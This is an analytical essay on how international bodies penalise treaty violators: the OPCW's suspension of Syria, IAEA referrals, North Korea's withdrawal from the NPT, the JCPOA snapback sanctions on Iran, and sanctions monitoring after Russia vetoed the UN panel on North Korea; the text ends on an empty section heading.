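The Executive Council set that deadline on 9 July 2020, three months after investigators blamed Syria for the attacks on Ltamenah. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original 2013 declaration. The request passed with 29 votes, one more than the minimum. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and 9 members abstained. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of the three.

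On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The suspension needed 68 of the 102 votes cast for or against. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those that voted against. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights in this way.

OPCW's decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Executive Council, and to hold office in any OPCW body. Syria could still attend meetings and circulate documents, and it still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons. Reuters (2026) called the suspension "largely symbolic" but said it sent a political signal. In the deterrence model, a response had become certain, but it did the violator almost no harm.

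### The recommended limits on chemical trade

In November 2023, on a proposal from 48 countries, the Conference decided that Syria's continued possession and use of chemical weapons had caused "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the Convention. This finding allowed the Conference to recommend collective measures.

The Conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemical precursors, equipment that could also make weapons, and related technology. It took the list of goods from a 2006 UN document that the Security Council had used for its sanctions on North Korea. It also asked members to help with criminal investigations of the attacks, and told the Director-General to report each year what he knew about transfers to Syria of chemicals the Convention controls. It sent the decision to the General Assembly and the Security Council and urged them to act.

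One clause in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023) extends reporting on transfers of controlled chemicals beyond Syria. The Director-General must also report on transfers to any other member state that the OPCW identifies in future as responsible for a chemical attack. Suppliers can therefore expect some publicity without a new vote.

The trade measures were only a recommendation, to be carried out "in accordance with national laws". The United States and the European Union already restricted such exports to Syria. Russia and Iran, the Assad government's main allies, had opposed the suspension and were free to ignore the recommendation. It probably changed little, because the states most likely to follow it already had restrictions in place.

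### What the penalty did and what the change of government did

The Conference recorded in the same 2023 decision that Syria had still not completed any of the steps demanded in 2020. Russia disagreed, telling the Security Council in December 2023 that Damascus had fully met its disarmament obligations. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation, by October 2024 inspectors had listed 26 unresolved issues in Syria's declaration and the government had amended it 20 times.

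Assad fled in December 2024, and the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus two months later. The new authorities accepted all of the organisation's mandates, including the one to identify attackers. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that inspectors had visited 23 sites by January 2026. They suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the programme beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

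The most important discoveries were the rockets and aerial bombs of May 2026, which *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026) described as previously undeclared. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026). The bombs resembled those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017, and the rockets resembled those fired at Ghouta in 2013. The inspectors had found the kind of weapon that the Executive Council, in 2020, gave Syria 90 days to declare. The Council had been right that Syria was hiding weapons, but the suspension had not made Assad's government give them up.

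The order of events makes it fairly clear that the change of government, rather than the suspension, led Syria to cooperate. Under Assad, Syria met none of the suspension's conditions in more than three and a half years. It began to cooperate in February 2025, under a new government, while the suspension was still in force. The suspension also does not explain the absence of large chemical attacks after 2021, since allegations of new attacks had already become rare before the vote.

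The suspension may have had more influence on the new government, which wanted to restore Syria's standing abroad and could show progress by regaining its vote. But the government had much larger reasons to cooperate. The day before the OPCW restored Syria's rights, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The new leaders also had no reason to protect a programme that had been used against their own side in the war.

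### Restoring Syria's rights before it had met the conditions

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the steps demanded in 2020. The new government could not complete them quickly because it first had to find out what its predecessor had hidden. In June 2026 it added newly found munitions, materials and sites to Syria's declaration, but Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of that month.

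The OPCW's members had already bypassed the condition in November 2025, when the Conference authorised the Executive Council to decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made" and added that this set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, adopting a proposal by Qatar that 66 other countries co-sponsored. The same day it approved a plan for verifying the destruction of some of the weapons and inspection arrangements for two storage sites.

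Relaxing the condition may lead future violators to expect the OPCW to settle for less than it first demands, despite what the Conference wrote about precedent. But keeping Syria suspended would have punished a government for secrets it was helping to uncover, and the members kept all of Syria's obligations in place. Iraq had shown in the 1990s that a state may stop cooperating if it concludes that cooperation will not end its penalties.

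Syria then destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs, which the OPCW verified in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. Israeli air strikes had complicated the search for remnants, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 for security reasons. The Director-General estimated that the remaining work would need about 12.3 million euros in additional funds in 2027.

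### What the IAEA can take away

Under the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members, the IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. It does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, but it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board before making the finding.

If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute allows the Board to cut off assistance and call for the return of nuclear material and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend the privileges of a member that persistently violates its agreements, but it has apparently never done so over a safeguards breach.

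Governments drafted these penalties in the 1950s, when they expected the IAEA to become a major supplier of nuclear fuel and equipment, but it never did. States mostly buy reactors and fuel from one another, and the agency mainly provides training and help with uses such as medicine and farming. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea, for example, copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of the uranium itself. A demand to return supplies would have taken little from its weapons programme.

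The IAEA Board suspended non-medical assistance to North Korea in June 1994. It also cut 22 of Iran's 55 assistance projects in 2007, but only after the Security Council had ordered limits on nuclear aid to Iran. Neither government changed its policy as a result.

The Board can show favouritism in deciding whether a state is non-compliant. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant or report it to the Security Council. There were grounds for leniency, because South Korea had volunteered the information and the quantities were very small. But it was also an American ally, and Iran, then under investigation for its own undeclared work, could reasonably complain of a double standard.

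A large contributor can also partly make up for having no veto by withholding money. The IAEA's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel in 1981, after the Israeli attack on Iraq's reactor, and narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials a year later. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, walked out and withheld payment. It returned in 1983, after the agency had confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

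### Why only one referral led to sanctions

The Board's main power is to send a case to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

| Case | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | Russia and China on the Board | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | Russia for, China against | A resolution calling on it to comply, without sanctions |
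| North Korea, February 2003 | 31, 0, 2 | Russia abstained, China for | No resolution until 2006, after missile tests |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Both for | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | Both against | None |
| Iran, found non-compliant in June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Both against | The Board did not report the finding until September 2026 |

The size of the majority on the Board had little effect on whether the Security Council acted. The largest majority, against North Korea in 2003, led to no Council action for more than three years. The majority against Iran in 2006 was smaller, but the Council's permanent members had already agreed on what to do. Their foreign ministers met in London that January, shortly after Iran had broken the agency's seals on enrichment equipment, and agreed that the Board should report Iran and that the Council would wait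 until March before acting. Russia and China had abstained when the Board first found Iran non-compliant in September 2005. The Board then put off the report, which gave diplomats five months to persuade them.

The Syrian referral concerned a building at Dair Alzour that Israel had bombed in 2007. The IAEA concluded that it was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. When the Board voted, almost four years after the bombing, the Council was already divided over Assad's suppression of protests. Russia and China argued that a destroyed building posed no threat to peace. That is a reasonable argument about urgency, but it would excuse any violator whose facility someone else destroys. The agency waited fourteen years for broad access to related sites, which Syria granted in June 2025, again under the new government.

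The finding against Iran in June 2025 had less time to have an effect. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites nine days later. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a rule that did not depend on the Board's report.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea also shows how a state can escape a treaty body altogether. In early 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It cited an American military exercise with South Korea and said that the United States had fabricated the intelligence behind the IAEA's request.

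Article X of the NPT allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. After North Korea gave notice in 1993, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, every permanent member except China and most of the elected members seemed ready to demand that it stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons, but China refused. Resolution 825, adopted that May with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to reconsider and to admit inspectors. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal was to take effect.

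North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002, after the United States had accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its 1993 withdrawal notice, suspended with one day left, was valid again and that it would be out of the treaty the next day. China voted on the IAEA Board to report the case to the Security Council, but opposed any action by the Council and hosted talks among six countries instead. The Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII, with China's vote, only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

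China's preference for negotiation had some basis. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for nearly a decade, which no IAEA penalty had come close to doing. But China removed much of the pressure to reach a second agreement by blocking even a demand that North Korea keep to its obligations during the talks.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue from the drafting history that the Council could have forbidden the withdrawal. American and Soviet negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but added the duty to notify the Council and give reasons. When Brazil objected that this limited the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed and pointed to the Council's responsibility for peace. The argument is persuasive on the Council's powers, but a withdrawing state's patron on the Council can veto their use.

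Germany proposed in 2004 that a state in breach should not be able to withdraw. France wanted the Council to be able to stop a withdrawing state from using nuclear supplies it had acquired as a member and make it return them to its suppliers. Suppliers could write the French condition into their export contracts without waiting for the Council, but it would only work against states that depend on imports.

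### Do penalties cost inspectors their access?

Some governments object to penalties because a penalized state may shut inspectors out, leaving the world knowing less than before. The clearest example is North Korea, which quit the IAEA three days after the Board suspended assistance to it in June 1994. Iran responded to the referral of February 2006 by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and did not resume it for ten years. Iran kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites, but the agency lost much of its ability to look for secret ones.

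Syria's record is more mixed. After the suspension, its formal consultations with the OPCW's experts stopped. The next round, in autumn 2023, came more than two and a half years after the last one before the vote (United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). The immediate dispute was over a visa for one of the experts. Syria had disclosed parts of its programme bit by bit in the earlier rounds, but seven years of talks had not revealed the bombs and rockets found in 2026. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) dates the old government's obstruction back more than eleven years, to well before the suspension.

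The objection that penalties can lead a state to restrict inspections is strongest where inspectors already see a great deal and the state can lawfully reduce their access, as Iran did in 2006. It is much weaker where the state is already hiding what matters. Treaty bodies can limit the risk by taking away votes, offices and trade while leaving every duty to admit inspectors in force, as the OPCW did with Syria, so that barring inspectors would be a further breach. But a legal duty does not guarantee access. North Korea let inspectors stay at its main reactor site until 2002, eight years after it left the IAEA, because the United States had offered it fuel oil and new reactors in return.

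## Snapback sanctions, which return unless the Council votes otherwise

UN sanctions bind every member state, unlike any penalty the OPCW or the IAEA can impose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept a veto from blocking their return, but only in that case. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran on the condition that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, a rule diplomats call snapback.

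### Why the negotiators wanted it

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. They ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and restricted its arms trade, finance and shipping. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would cut its centrifuges by two-thirds, give up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, and enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. In return, the others would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

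Iran could reverse its side of this bargain alone by reinstalling centrifuges, but the Council could reimpose sanctions only with a new resolution, which Russia or China might veto. The United States and its European allies therefore had good reason not to give up the old sanctions unless they could restore them without Russian or Chinese consent.

Dmitry Polyanskiy, a Russian diplomat at the UN, wrote in 2025 that the negotiators added snapback in the final stage of the talks, and that Iran's consent showed it did not intend to break the deal (Polyanskiy, 2025, in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*). When the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement on 20 July 2015, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, stressed that sanctions would return if Iran did not comply. Her Russian counterpart, Vitaly Churkin, stressed the "reliable filters" for settling disagreements first, according to the United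 Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Ten years later, their governments were arguing about whether a complaint had to go through those procedures before it could reach the Council.

### From complaint to sanctions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the snapback rule, and the JCPOA, attached to it, describes the steps that come before.

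| Step | Time allowed | Can Iran's patron stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A participant complains to the Joint Commission, where all participants sit | 15 days, or longer by consensus | No |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider the complaint | 15 days, or longer for ministers by consensus | No; the board's opinion is not binding |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | No |
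| The complainant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" | None set | No |
| The Council votes on a resolution to continue sanctions relief | 30 days from the notice | No; it can only vote for relief |
| The six earlier resolutions apply again | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day | Only through a new resolution, which others can veto |

If no member proposes the resolution on continuing sanctions relief within ten days of the notice, the Council's president must propose it. This prevents Iran's supporters from stalling by keeping the question off the agenda.

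Because that resolution is worded to continue sanctions relief, a permanent member can use its veto to restore sanctions, whereas under the normal procedure a veto can only block them. The draft needs nine votes and no veto to pass, so France alone can end the relief even if the other fourteen members vote to continue it. A complainant without a veto, such as Germany, needs an ally that has one, or needs at least seven of the fifteen members to vote against the draft or abstain.

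The complainant does not have to prove anything to an independent body. Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant "believes" there has been significant non-performance, a term that neither the resolution nor the nuclear deal defines. The procedure does not involve the Council determining that Iran failed to perform, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that the Council did so before restoring sanctions.

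The complainant can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed while relief was in force, if those contracts complied with the deal and the resolutions. Without this protection, few companies would have risked doing business in Iran.

Iran could also bring a complaint, but snapback was useless to it because the only sanctions that could return were those on Iran. If others broke the deal, Iran's remedy was to stop carrying out its own commitments.

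### The American attempt of 2020

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits in stages.

By the summer of 2020, UN restrictions on Iran's arms trade were about to expire. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that Resolution 2231 had kept them for only five years. On 14 August the United States asked the Council to extend them. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later the United States gave notice of snapback under the nuclear deal, which it had already left.

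In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the American ambassador, Craft (2020), based the claim on the resolution's text. Paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 lets any "participant State" give notice. She argued that the drafters had added the word "State" to exclude the European Union, so they knew how to limit the right and could have required a state to be participating when it gave notice. She also argued that only the Council could change the list of participants.

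The US argument was serious, but accepting it would have let a state withhold everything it had promised and still punish the other side for failing to keep its promises. Trump's own order of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected the notice. The Council's presidents, Indonesia in August and Niger in September, declined to act on it, so nobody put a resolution on continuing sanctions relief to a vote. The United States announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back, but the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions machinery, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

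The failure showed that even an "automatic" procedure depended on the Council's president, the Secretariat and other governments accepting that a state entitled to start it had done so. The United States argued that no vote was necessary, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing.

### The European attempt of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had never left the deal. Their ambassadors gave the Council formal notice in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025). The letter cited IAEA figures from May 2025, when Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The E3 saw no credible civilian use for this material. Iran's total stockpile was more than forty times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), and the agency had lost access to Iran's nuclear sites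 after the Israeli and American strikes in June.

Before giving notice, the Europeans had offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said Iran had not taken up the offer. They also wanted to finish the process before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if permanent members had no veto.

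A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months. Russia argued that Iran was meeting the Europeans' conditions because it had signed an agreement with the IAEA, in Cairo on 9 September, that covered all its nuclear facilities. France replied that Iran had still not disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but opposed the extension because it set no concrete, timed steps for restoring access. The proposal failed on 26 September, with the vote again 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

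The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Some UN documents therefore date the return to 28 September. The Secretariat notified member states and put the old sanctions lists back online, which it had not done in 2020.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions are in force

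Russia, China and Iran say that the Europeans never validly triggered snapback. Polyanskiy argued that a complainant must first exhaust the dispute procedure, and that the Joint Commission had never decided to start it. He added that the rules did not explain how the procedure began, when its time limits started to run or which days counted toward them.

The E3 answered that they had referred Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020 and that its coordinator had acknowledged the referral the same day. The participants then agreed to allow more time, and their ministers met that December. During talks in 2022, Iran twice turned down compromises the coordinator had proposed.

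The European case is weakest where the three governments relied on a referral more than five years old, with no formal record that each stage had ended. But the Russian reading causes a bigger problem. If the Joint Commission first had to agree by consensus to start the dispute procedure, Iran or Russia could block every complaint, and the negotiators would have moved the veto from the Council to the Commission instead of removing it. The JCPOA allows a participant to refer a complaint to the Commission without asking for consent, and to go to the Council if unsatisfied with the outcome. Resolution 2231 also only "encourages" participants to use the procedure.

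A second argument is that the Europeans lacked standing to trigger snapback. Polyanskiy cited a 1971 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice for the principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to perform its own duties. He blamed the United States for the collapse of the deal and accused the Europeans of going along with American sanctions. The EU had also kept sanctions it had promised to lift in October 2023. Iran says it used the dispute procedure in May 2018, and that when ministerial talks failed to restore the benefits of the deal, the JCPOA entitled it to reduce its commitments (Iranian Foreign Ministry).

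Much of this is right as an account of how the deal failed. Iran was complying when the United States left, and it then lost most of the trade it had been promised. The Europeans built a payment channel to get around American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. The argument is weaker as a legal objection to the E3's notice, because the United States left the deal and the E3 did not. Iran was also already far above the nuclear limits by October 2023, which the Europeans gave as their reason for keeping their sanctions.

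The two sides also disagree about whether the JCPOA was legally binding. Polyanskiy said that it became binding when the Council endorsed it and attached it to a resolution, which would make the American withdrawal a breach of international law. Craft had argued in 2020 that "endorse" expresses only political support. She pointed out that the resolution makes selected paragraphs of its second annex binding, which would be pointless if every annex were already binding. Here the American reading fits the text better. Under that reading, a state could abandon the deal without breaking the law, so Iran had accepted automatic sanctions in exchange for promises that nobody could enforce.

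Since 2025, Iran has mainly argued that Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and that the Council's Iranian file closed with it. The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* that a completed snapback had already cancelled that expiry. Paragraphs 9 and 12 of the resolution support the E3. The expiry argument therefore works only if the snapback was invalid, and it adds little to the other objections.

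No court has ruled on the dispute. In March 2026, Russia and China objected to a Council meeting on the restored sanctions. The Council voted 11 to 2 to hold it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Because the vote was procedural, neither country could veto it. The vote showed that most members treated the sanctions as valid, but it could not bind Russia or China to that view.

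In a letter of 2 December 2026 to the Secretary-General and the Council's president, the Iranian diplomat Gholamhossein Darzi repeated Iran's view that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. He wrote that there was no legal basis for the Secretary-General's latest report on the resolution, for further IAEA reports under it, or for Council meetings about it.

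### What the clause changed in practice

Snapback gave willing governments a legal basis for sanctions that Russia and China would otherwise have vetoed. The EU restored its matching sanctions within two days. The restored UN sanctions matter most for countries whose laws let them freeze assets or stop shipments only when the Council requires it, and for banks and insurers that want a clear rule. The United States had imposed heavy sanctions of its own since 2018, so it needed the UN sanctions much less.

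Snapback did not make governments that reject the decision comply. Russia and China deny that there is any Council decision for them to carry out, and they can veto any penalty for ignoring it. The drafters had reversed the veto only for the return of the sanctions, so the two countries kept their usual powers over everything that came next, including monitoring. The sanctions committee still has no chair, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to extend the mandate of its panel of experts, The National reported.

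The sanctions had also not restored the inspectors' access by March 2026, when France said that secrecy still surrounded the stockpile. Military attacks on Iran make it hard to isolate the sanctions' effect. The deterrence condition may explain why the threat had become weak by 2025. Snapback made a response more likely, but American sanctions were already doing much of the harm, so Iran had less left to lose.

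A breach was also less likely to bring a response than the word "automatic" suggests. Iran had broken the nuclear limits for six years before the Europeans gave notice. Their hesitation was understandable, because snapback restored all six resolutions at once, which was too severe for a small breach, and Iran had warned that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A clause that restored sanctions in stages would have been easier to use early, when Iran's stockpile was only slightly over the limit.

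### Terms that a future clause would have to settle

The expiry date put pressure on the Europeans rather than on Iran. Snapback took 30 days and the power to use it expired on 18 October 2025, so they had to give notice by mid-September, whatever the state of the talks. Otherwise they would have lost the power for good, and Iran would have been free of UN restrictions while inspectors were still shut out. An agreement could instead keep the clause in force until inspectors confirm compliance. Under the JCPOA, such a finding could bring some later steps forward, but those steps would happen on a fixed date even without one. The accused state could fairly object to an open-ended clause, because inspectors may never be able to give complete assurance and the threat would then be permanent.

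The drafters could have prevented the 2020 dispute with one sentence saying whether a state that leaves the deal loses the right to give notice. They should also have said when each stage of the dispute procedure starts and ends. Such gaps matter more in a snapback clause than in an ordinary treaty, because a patron that cannot veto the sanctions will look for a reason to call them void.

Letting one state start the process makes the clause hard to block, but that state could act on thin evidence or use the threat to extract concessions on other subjects. Requiring two complainants from different regions would reduce that risk. So would requiring the inspectors' governing board, where no state has a veto, to find non-compliance first. Requiring a board finding would have allowed the European notice, since the IAEA Board had made one in June 2025, and would have stopped the American notice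 in 2020. But it would also have exposed the process to the delays and political bargaining that affect the Board's decisions.

A state that expects to be accused of violations has strong reasons to refuse any version of snapback. Polyanskiy pointed out that Resolution 2231 provides no way to lift the sanctions a second time. The Council would have to pass a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, keeping the sanctions in force indefinitely even if Iran returned to full compliance. Iran accepted these terms when it was already under UN sanctions, so snapback could only restore its earlier situation. A government with no sanctions to lift would be accepting a new risk and getting much less in return.

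The permanent members also protected themselves by stating, in paragraph 27 of the resolution, that the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent for any other state. Future negotiators can still copy snapback, but Iran's experience gives the weaker party a reason to demand that the other side face a penalty too, since the United States could leave the JCPOA without one.

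## Monitoring sanctions after a veto ends the UN expert panel

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea and Iran have no end date, so they stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that. The mandate of the experts who report on compliance usually lasts about a year, and the Council must vote to renew it. A permanent member that cannot get the sanctions repealed can therefore veto the renewal. The sanctions then remain binding, but the UN has no investigators to check whether states comply.

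A panel of experts is a small group of specialists in fields such as shipping, finance and weapons, appointed by the Secretary-General. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, describes the panel's job in its statement *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* as reporting on how states carry out or evade the sanctions, recommending improvements and assisting the Council's sanctions committee. The experts ask governments and companies for records, but cannot compel anyone to answer. They also track ships, and examine seized cargo if the state holding it lets them. Their reports name ships, firms and officials that the committee could add to its blacklist.

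Drafters could protect a panel by letting it continue for as long as the sanctions do, unless the Council voted to close it. A veto would then keep the panel open. Members have preferred short mandates, which let them review a panel's work and cost. A short mandate also allowed Russia to end the joint investigation in Syria in 2017 by vetoing its renewal.

### Russia closes the North Korea panel

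The Council created its North Korea panel in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, and renewed it every year until 2024. Its eight experts included a national of each permanent member. On 28 March 2024, thirteen Council members voted to extend the panel for another year, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. The panel closed at the end of April.

Russia had wanted the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions, and China supported the idea. Russia also said that the panel had lost its objectivity and mostly repeated Western information. The complaint about open-ended sanctions has some merit, because the United States alone can keep them in force indefinitely, whatever North Korea does. But closing the panel did not shorten the sanctions. Russia also had its own interest in closing the panel, which had begun to examine reports that Russia was buying North Korean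 weapons for its war in Ukraine, a trade Russia had voted in the Council to ban.

### Eleven governments set up their own team

In October 2024 eleven states created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work outside the UN. The members are the United States and ten of its allies and close partners: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, where some of the workers and companies under investigation operate.

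The team had published three reports by September 2026, each on a single subject. The first, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. In the text posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the team accused both countries of flagrant violations in 2024. It said North Korea had shipped artillery, ballistic missiles and combat vehicles to Russia, and Russia had sent air defence systems to North Korea and trained North Korean troops.

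The second report, from October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The team estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.84 billion in cryptocurrency over 21 months, about half of it in one theft from the exchange Bybit, according to WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025). The team also found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, including China, Russia, Laos and Nigeria. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) adds that North Korean officials used a form of cryptocurrency to trade in military equipment and copper.

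*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from 38 North, an American publication on North Korea, called the second report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. The report drew on private security companies as well as governments and open sources. But the thefts continued, according to the US State Department, which alleged in January 2026 that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months since the report came out (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

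### How many North Koreans work abroad

The MSMT published its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, on 16 September 2026. In 2017 the Council had barred states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required states to send existing workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries and had earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

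According to the report, the North Korean state takes 80 to 90 per cent of its overseas workers' wages, and some workers end up owing it money. Russia admits many of them on student visas to disguise their employment, and some build military drones at factories in Alabuga, in Tatarstan. China sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 workers from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

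The team relied on information from its member governments and on open sources. It warned 35 countries before publication, giving them a chance to reply, and printed the replies that contained new and substantive information. The number is larger than 17 probably because the report also lists countries that hosted workers in the past. Governments that show they have investigated or sent workers home can expect favourable mention in later publications. This is a sensible incentive because the team cannot order anyone to act.

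The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from China.

| Where the workers are | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| All other countries (by subtraction) | 600 | 1,280 |
| Total | 35,600 | 101,280 |

China accounts for 50,000 of the 65,680-worker difference between the two totals, or about three-quarters. The Chinese government could count the workers there, but it has not published a figure, so outsiders have to estimate from border crossings, company records and intelligence. The total of 101,280 looks more precise than it is because it adds a small, fairly exact number to two very rough ones.

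The estimates of income are also hard to check. According to the report, workers in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average, and those in China may earn as little as a fifth of that in some industries. Yet even if every worker earned the Russian average, the total would be only $267 million to $760 million, below the published estimate at both ends of the range. A few thousand IT workers could make up the difference, since the team thinks they may earn up to $10,000 a month. The income estimate therefore probably depends heavily on a small group whose earnings are well hidden.

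The evidence is good enough to establish a breach, because almost no North Koreans can legally earn wages abroad under the sanctions, and even the low estimate is over 35,000. The team's "high confidence" in its findings is reasonable for the existence of the programme but not for its size. The figures cannot show whether the sanctions are working better or worse than before, because the range of estimates is too wide to detect a rise or fall of 10,000 workers.

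The UN panel's evidence on this subject was no better. According to NK News, the panel's last report said that about 100,000 North Koreans were working in some 40 countries and earning about $500 million a year, but the figures came from a single member state. The coalition's wide range better reflects what outsiders know, though newspapers can easily omit it. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* gave the team's estimate as "around 100,000", which is close to the top of the range.

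### The sanctions of October 2026

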